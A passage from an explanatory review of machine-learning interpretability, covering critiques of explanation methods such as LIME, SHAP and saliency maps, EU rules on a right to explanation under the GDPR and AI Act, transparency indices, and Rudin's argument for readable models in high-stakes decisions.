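Lipton also questions the link between interpretability and trust. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a good record of accuracy should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling comfortable with the model, or being willing to hand over control because the model makes mistakes only where people would too. This last meaning is closest to Lee and See's, and information about which cases the model gets wrong would support this kind of trust more than an explanation of a single prediction.

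Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a model or present it to a person in understandable terms. They argue that people need it when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, as with fairness or safety. People don't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because its task is clear and it has a long record.

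"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" criticizes researchers for often judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and describes three ways to test it.

| Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Real | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Lay people | Simplified | Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
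| Nobody | Proxy measure | A program counts the branches in a decision tree |

The first kind of test gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources. The third requires few, but it depends on earlier experiments having shown that the proxy matters to people. Ribeiro and colleagues used the second kind when they asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose a classifier, and the third when they counted how many of the right words LIME recovered. They ran no test of the first kind, although their opening example is a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis of flu. Experiments in which explanations accompany real decisions became more common from 2018.

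*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) surveyed more than 250 works from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller did this because most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own sense of a good explanation.

Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why the bank refused the loan usually means why it refused rather than approved, or why it refused them and not their neighbour. The two questions may need different answers. Explanations are also selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and their biases influence the choice. They are social, because a good explainer takes into account what the listener already believes. People also find statistics unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are given a cause too.

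Counterfactual explanations fit the first finding well, and LIME's limit on the number of words fits the second. SHAP fits less well because it gives every input a number and compares the prediction with an average that the applicant may never have thought about. However, Miller's findings describe what people accept as an explanation, and people can readily accept a wrong one.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

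An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants from a certain district, and the bank trains a second program on loan officers' past letters to explain the refusals. That program might produce a letter telling an applicant that their savings were too low. The letter sounds like a loan officer's, but savings had nothing to do with the decision. The applicant will then try to save more, and a court that reads the letter will see no sign of discrimination.

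Lipton had already raised this danger in 2016. Developers who improve explanations according to how satisfied people are with them may, intentionally or not, produce explanations that are convincing but misleading. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officials may credit an applicant's "leadership" for a decision that really reflects race or sex. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because it serves the explainer's wish to persuade.

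Researchers can easily measure how plausible an explanation is by asking people. Measuring its faithfulness requires comparing it with what the model actually did, which nobody can interpret directly, so researchers looked for indirect tests that an unfaithful method would fail.

### Randomizing the model

Saliency maps are among the most popular explanations for image classifiers. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the classifier's score, a quantity called the gradient. The map often looks convincing because it traces the outline of the object in the picture, such as a bird or a tumour.

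*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. The first test replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so its map should look quite different. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized at least 95% of the shuffled labels. If a method gives the same map for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot be showing what the correctly trained network learned about the images.

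| Saliency method | Result when the network's numbers become random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map barely changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outline survives, but which pixels count for or against the answer changes |

The methods in the last row are the most likely to fool a person, because the bird is still recognizable in their maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from the methods that failed were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a classifier. A radiologist shown an outlined tumour could easily conclude that the classifier had found it, even though the method would have drawn much the same outline for an untrained network.

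*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of the sanity checks depend on the images. It used constructed pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map looked different for a random network, so it passed. The original photographs may have been a poor test, since a map of a picture with one prominent object will tend to show that object whatever the network has learned. The reply weakens the general case against guided backpropagation, but it gives less support for using the method to check a classifier on ordinary photographs, where it did fail.

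A map that passes the tests changes when the network changes, so it depends on the network in some way, but it may still misrepresent what the network does.

### Methods that disagree

Another indirect test is to explain the same prediction with several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan differ on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

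Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP. They trained a neural network to predict, from seven facts about a defendant, whether COMPAS would rate that person as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom facts that ranked high with one method tended to rank low with the other. The methods agreed somewhat better on which five facts were the most important, but this overstates their agreement, because any two lists of five facts out of seven share at least three, and two random lists would overlap by 71% on average.

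The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles, where each word is an input. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words held the same position in both methods' rankings. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

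About 25 researchers and practitioners then looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When SHAP was one of the two methods, they usually picked it. In a courtroom or a bank, the stated reason for a decision would then depend partly on which software the data scientist preferred.

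The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure somewhat different things. SHAP compares a prediction with an average, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input. But users mistakenly treat the results as measures of the same thing, and the bar charts that display them look alike.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make the explanations less confusing for users, but two methods that agree can both be misleading. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are good, and recommends using them alongside other checks.

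### Impossibility results

People often use these methods to find out what happens to a model's output when an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the methods can do no better than guessing for this purpose. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline such as the average. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would have on its own.

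To see why, suppose another bank's model looks only at income. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 70, and the average score is 55. Any complete method must give income a value of +15, because income is the only input that can account for the 15-point difference. The score might keep rising with income, or it might fall once income passes £35,000 because the loan is meant for people of modest means. If both versions of the model give this applicant 70 and have an average of 55, the explanation is +15 either way, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a pay rise would help.

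For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a medical test. A user looks at the explanation and decides whether the output rises or falls with the input. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where each rate is the one for the model on which the user does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so does just as well. The theorem applies whenever the model could be almost any of a large family of flexible functions, which is true of neural networks. It does not apply to simple weighted sums, for which SHAP gives the right answer.

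The theorem's worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used each explanation method to infer whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

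Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry rule for patients had no effect on survival, which does not follow. They propose testing the model directly instead, by changing the input many times and recording how the output changes. For the applicant on £40,000, that means running the application again with £41,000, £42,000 and so on. This is similar to a counterfactual explanation.

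Other critics object to Shapley values themselves. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against them except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input irrelevant to the prediction can get a nonzero value, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones.

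An invented example shows what "irrelevant" means here. A lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half the applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor. If an applicant has a high income and no guarantor, the income alone is enough to explain the approval. But the Shapley value of the missing guarantor is −12.5 percentage points, because someone who knew only that the applicant had no guarantor would expect a lower chance of approval than average.

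### Replies and later use

Defenders of SHAP can reasonably reply that, in this last case, the missing guarantor did make approval less likely than average until the income was known, which is what a Shapley value measures. Similarly, the +15 for the applicant on £40,000 correctly measures how far that applicant stands above the average. On this view, the methods are sound and people misread them. The defence is right about the mathematics but leaves most of the practical problem unsolved, since an applicant, a doctor or a regulator will usually want to know what would change the result, or what settled it.

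Some researchers have looked for a way around the theorems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one by one fails even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that scoring them in groups can succeed. It uses this result to design a neural network that predicts from groups of inputs. Others concluded that important decisions should use only models that need no separate explanation.

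*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that researchers had already fixed or replaced many of the flawed techniques, but argues that this is not enough because the same habits would produce new flaws. It calls on researchers to make claims about their methods that an experiment could prove wrong, which few of the early papers did.

Researchers still use some of the tests and definitions from these years. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' first test to a new kind of image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. The maps changed greatly when the classifier's parameters were randomized, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model's parameters.

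*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) uses Miller's account as its framework for studying methods that explain models linking pictures with text. It combines measurements with experiments on how people interpret the results. Art historians argue over what a picture means, so there may be no correct map to compare an explanation with, and the researchers also want to know how informed viewers react. A bank or a hospital has less excuse for relying only on viewers' reactions, because it can change an input, rerun the model and check whether the explanation was right.

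## Transparency and accuracy in guidelines and law, 2016 to 2026

Explanation methods help a bank's rejected applicants only if the bank has some reason to use them. The European Union has gone furthest in making explanations a legal duty, through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Much of the AI Act's vocabulary came from ethics guidelines published in the years between.

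### Explicability and the EU guidelines

In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of principles for AI from bodies such as a committee of the UK House of Lords. Most of the 47 principles fitted under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle, explicability, to cover what the four headings left out. It combines intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, with accountability, which concerns who is responsible for the way it works.

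They argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. For example, a patient cannot make an informed choice to let a machine decide without some idea of how it would do so. But explicability combines intelligibility and accountability, and a system can have one without the other. A hospital could accept full liability for a scoring system that nobody understands, and an anonymous programmer could publish a decision tree that anyone can follow. An organization that promises explicability may therefore deliver only whichever of the two it finds easier.

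The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed explicability as one of four ethical principles and turned the principles into seven requirements, two of which cover transparency and accuracy.

| Requirement | Part | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Traceability | Records of the data, labelling and algorithms, so that someone can find the cause of a mistake |
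| Transparency | Explainability | An ability to explain both the technical process and the human decisions around it |
| Transparency | Communication | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and how accurate and limited it is |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security | Protection against attacks |
| Technical robustness and safety | Fallback plan | A safe way to continue or stop when something goes wrong |
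| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy | Correct judgements and, where errors are unavoidable, an indication of how likely they are |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability | Consistent results that others can reproduce |

The guidelines treat explanations as part of transparency. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives. The expert group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a black box produced a particular output, and in those cases it accepted substitutes such as traceability and clear communication about what the system can do. It also accepted that developers may have to trade some accuracy for explainability, or the reverse. A hospital could therefore have followed the guidelines while using a neural network that nobody could interpret to predict pneumonia deaths,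 provided it had good records and safeguards. The guidelines were voluntary and set no minimum accuracy.

### Ethics washing

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, was one of the sharpest critics. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article from April 2019, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

The guidelines partly anticipate this objection. Their glossary acknowledges that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends the idea of trust to everyone involved in making and running a system. "Trustworthy AI" then means AI whose makers and operators deserve trust. This answers the logical objection, but customers who see the phrase on a product will probably not read it that way. Some philosophers, including Simion and Kelp, defend the literal meaning.

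Metzinger also alleged ethics washing, in which companies organize ethical debates to distract the public and to prevent or delay binding rules. By Metzinger's count, the group included only four ethicists, while industry was heavily represented. Metzinger and a colleague were to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Under pressure from other members, the red lines became "critical concerns" in the final text. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

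Later events partly support both sides. The AI Act's preamble refers to the group's seven requirements, and the Act turns several of them into legal duties. It also bans some kinds of social scoring, one of the proposed red lines, though it does not cover military systems. The guidelines did not prevent legislation, but the Act came five years after them, and its main duties on transparency and accuracy will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. A critic could fairly call this a delay. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing moral philosophy altogether because companies misuse it.

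### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

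The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but create no duties on their own.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the law would effectively create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general account of how a system works from an explanation of a particular decision. A bank gives a general account if it tells every applicant that it considers income and missed payments, and explains a decision if it tells one applicant that their income of £30,000 was too low.

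Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR guaranteed only a general account of how a system works, not an explanation of a particular decision. Lawmakers had discussed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it out. Article 15 also refers to the "envisaged consequences" of processing, which suggests information that an organization could give before it made any decision. Organizations might easily avoid even this requirement, because a decision might not count as solely automated if an employee played a small part in it.

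Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, and that people who don't know why they were refused can hardly contest the refusal. They also questioned the distinction, because if a system always gives the same output for the same inputs, a complete account of the system together with the applicant's data already explains the decision.

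In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would achieve much even if it existed, because most people lack the time and expertise to use it. They preferred to require companies to build better systems.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first considered who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German woman had been unable to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. If so, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the lender, which lacked the information to do so, and not on SCHUFA.

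In December 2023, the CJEU closed this gap. It ruled that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The ruling did not settle how much the credit agency must disclose.

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency then gave her showed very good credit standing. The agency said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

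An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling but decided that the agency had already complied, although the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

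The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It relied partly on recital 71 and partly on the argument, also made by Selbst and Powles, that people must understand a decision to contest it. The court drew that argument from its own earlier rulings. For decisions covered by Article 22, the ruling settles the main dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi.

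The law requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and concisely enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, partly to serve the aims of the GDPR. Such an explanation is easy to understand and reveals little about the formula, which makes it attractive to companies. But it does not list everything that counted against the person, so a company would still have to say which data it used.

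The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful. In CK's case, the CJEU said that if the agency had used a different profile from the one it showed her, it would have to explain how it got the real result. However, the judgment offers no test of whether an explanation is faithful. It also does not entitle CK to the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted her to use to check the answer.

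According to the CJEU, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. In Wisconsin, the judge who sentenced Loomis did not know how COMPAS weighed its factors. The CJEU's approach would at least let a judge examine the method behind a secret credit score, even if the person being scored could not.

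### Disclosure and accuracy under the AI Act

The GDPR covers the use of personal data, while the AI Act regulates AI systems more like products. The Act's strictest rules concern high-risk systems. Some of these are intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Others are products, such as medical devices, or safety components of products, that already fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Under the Act, a company that develops a system is its provider, and an organization that uses it is a deployer.

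Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", so transparency here includes interpretability. The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, limitations, known risks and the human oversight it needs, among other things. Where appropriate, the instructions also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. A hospital could use these figures to check whether a skin cancer program works less well on dark skin. Article 13 requires providers to give this information to deployers, such as the hospital, but not to patients.

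The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life and to declare that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions. Under the Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 15 sets no minimum percentage, and the same minimum would make little sense for both a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications.

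The choice of accuracy measure could matter as much as the level achieved. A regulator would surely reject the invented program that was 99% accurate because it called everyone healthy, but could find it harder to object if a provider declared only the best result from several reasonable measures. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the article with machine learning research and describes a gap between the legal terms and the technical literature, which those benchmarks and methods would need to bridge.

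### Who may ask for an explanation

The AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as power or water supply. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

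| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions based on personal data | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes them |
| Who must explain | The organization responsible for processing the data | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

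Article 86 covers many decisions that the GDPR right does not. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading an AI system's ranking must explain the rejection, even though a human made the decision. However, the explanation may be less detailed. The employer could say that a low ranking was one of three reasons, and it is unclear whether the "role" of the system includes why it ranked the applicant low. The employer may not know why if the provider's instructions do not help.

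The right in Article 86 also excludes many important decisions. A radiology program is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so if a radiologist recalls a woman because of the program's score, she cannot use Article 86 to ask why. The GDPR right probably would not help her either, because the radiologist makes the decision.

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, welcomes Article 86 but says its practical effect will probably be limited, because it applies only to certain high-risk systems and only where EU law does not already grant such a right. The European consumer organization BEUC, which had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively. If courts adopt that standard, as the CJEU did for the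 GDPR, a vague statement about the system's role will not be enough.

### Postponed dates

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both behind schedule.

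| Duty | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15, for products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | August 2, 2026 | Apparently unchanged |
| Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time for some existing systems |

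The Austrian social ministry's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 of the Act, which grants this right, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right against the bank before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The text does not clearly settle the question.

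High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A bank might therefore use an old scoring model for years without the accuracy declaration that a new one would need. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, so that some duties can be reduced for those products, possibly including those in Articles 13 and 15.

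The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* concern Article 50, which uses "transparency" in yet another sense. It requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to an AI, but doesn't require an explanation of how the chatbot produced its answer.

### NIST and ISO definitions

Companies that want more precise definitions often turn to voluntary documents, such as NIST's 2023 framework and several vocabularies from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO publishes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

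| Word | NIST framework | ISO documents |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | A combination of characteristics such as validity, safety, transparency and fairness | The ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify |
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | The availability of appropriate information about a system to stakeholders |
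| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | A system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand |
| Interpretability | The meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose | How well someone understands the way the underlying technology works |
| Accuracy | Closeness to true or accepted values | The same, since NIST borrowed this definition |

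The definitions of transparency and accuracy agree fairly well, but ISO and NIST almost reverse the definitions of explainability and interpretability. ISO's main AI vocabulary links explainability to the question "why", which NIST assigns to interpretability. An ISO report on testing AI systems links interpretability to how the technology works. A supplier could truthfully tell a hospital that its system is "explainable" under one definition without meeting the other, so a buyer would learn more by asking for the explanation itself.

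ISO's definition of trustworthiness requires a system to meet expectations verifiably, but does not specify whose expectations count. A bank and its applicants may expect very different things from a credit score, so a system could verifiably meet all of the bank's expectations while applicants find it unfair.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Transparency is easier to measure than trustworthiness because outsiders can check what a company has disclosed. The best-known measure for large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere started in 2023. It lists 100 pieces of information about a company's most important model and gives the company one point for each that it discloses.

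*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, divides its indicators into three groups. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of people who write or label data. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. The other 36 concern its use, such as how many people use it and which uses the company forbids.

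Seven of the 13 companies in this edition wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the remaining cases by discussion and then let the companies respond. The companies' corrections and additions raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into the process.

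| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 |

In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies earned on average 62% of the points for describing capabilities but 20% of those for data. Scores rose the following year, largely because companies published new information in reports written for the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took the rise as evidence that greater transparency is feasible.

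Wan and colleagues describe the drop in 2025 as a reversal of that progress. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the energy used to train its model in its 2024 disclosures but not in 2025. But the two averages are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team replaced 55 and altered 36, often to make them stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the particular abilities it trained the model for in the later stages of development.

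The set of companies also changed. All 14 in the 2024 edition wrote reports, and they averaged 58 points. In 2025, the seven that wrote reports averaged about 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. Those six included newcomers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The decline can still be real, since refusing to report is itself a loss of transparency, and companies that expect a poor score may be the ones that refuse. Among companies in both editions, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, but Amazon lost only two. Meta and OpenAI still wrote their own reports, but Mistral had stopped.

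IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. IBM was the only company to disclose its licensed data sources. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, compared with 69% for acceptable use policies. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. Yet IBM received every point for disclosing what goes into a model, so other companies' secrecy is at least partly a choice.

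Published information can also be hard to find. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies without reports. For the average company, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information the team had found on eight. The researchers had to check its results because some were irrelevant. A customer with less time to search would probably conclude that a company had disclosed less than it had.

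### What a transparency score leaves out

Every indicator counts equally toward the total. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, and one for revealing how much computing power it used for training, which only IBM and Writer did, so two companies with the same score may have disclosed very different things. A company can sometimes earn a point without revealing the information, by explaining that only a supplier has it or that a contract forbids its release.

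Companies also earn points for disclosing results, even bad ones. A company that reports huge carbon emissions gets the same point as one that reports tiny ones, and a company whose model does badly in a published safety test can still earn the point for the test. IBM's 95 does not mean that its model is the most accurate, the safest or the easiest to interpret. Even a credit agency with a perfect score would have told CK little about her refused contract.

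None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so the accuracy of their models is hard to judge. If a model's training data contained a test's questions and answers, a high score may partly reflect memorization instead of ability.

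## The dispute over whether trust needs interpretability, 2018 to 2024

European law lets a bank or an employer use a black-box model as long as the company can explain the results. Some computer scientists consider this compromise too weak and want important decisions to come only from models that people can understand. Some philosophers consider the explanations unnecessary because they think people can reasonably rely on a well-tested system that nobody understands.

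### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to keeping a black box and adding a post-hoc explanation from a method such as LIME or SHAP.

An explanation of a black box model cannot match the model perfectly. If it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a defendant or a patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

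An explanation can predict a model's output nearly every time and still give the wrong reason for it. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record will tend to score black defendants higher if these are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of those scores from race, but it would be wrong to conclude that the first model used race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake, because its journalists fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. The criticism does not apply to the error rates ProPublica reported, which came from simple counts.

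Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps of one photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. A developer who publishes only the husky map makes the network look sensible, although the map shows only which part of the picture mattered, not how the network used it.

Complicated scores are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, about 73% of defendants (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error. With three facts, about 3% would. COMPAS also doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

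### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's main exhibit is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years.

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
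4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the three rules in the Broward County data. It looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so it uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It found the best list in under a minute.

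The list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. But COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time, so matching it is weak evidence that a short list can match the best possible model. Rudin also cites studies in which readable and unreadable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

A readable list can still be unfair. This one relies on criminal records, so it probably has unequal error rates for black and white defendants too. But its first rule explicitly treats men and women differently, so a defendant such as Loomis, who objected to COMPAS taking gender into account, could see exactly how the list used it.

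### The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, and it included a graph of this trade-off. Rudin points out that the graph was not based on any data.

In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin's team found that performance differed by at most 1% between methods on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the models to find and fix problems in the data. Its most accurate models were short. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

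Rudin theorizes that this happens because many different models often fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and the larger that collection of good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin calls the collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The argument is a reason to look for a readable model, but not a guarantee that one exists.

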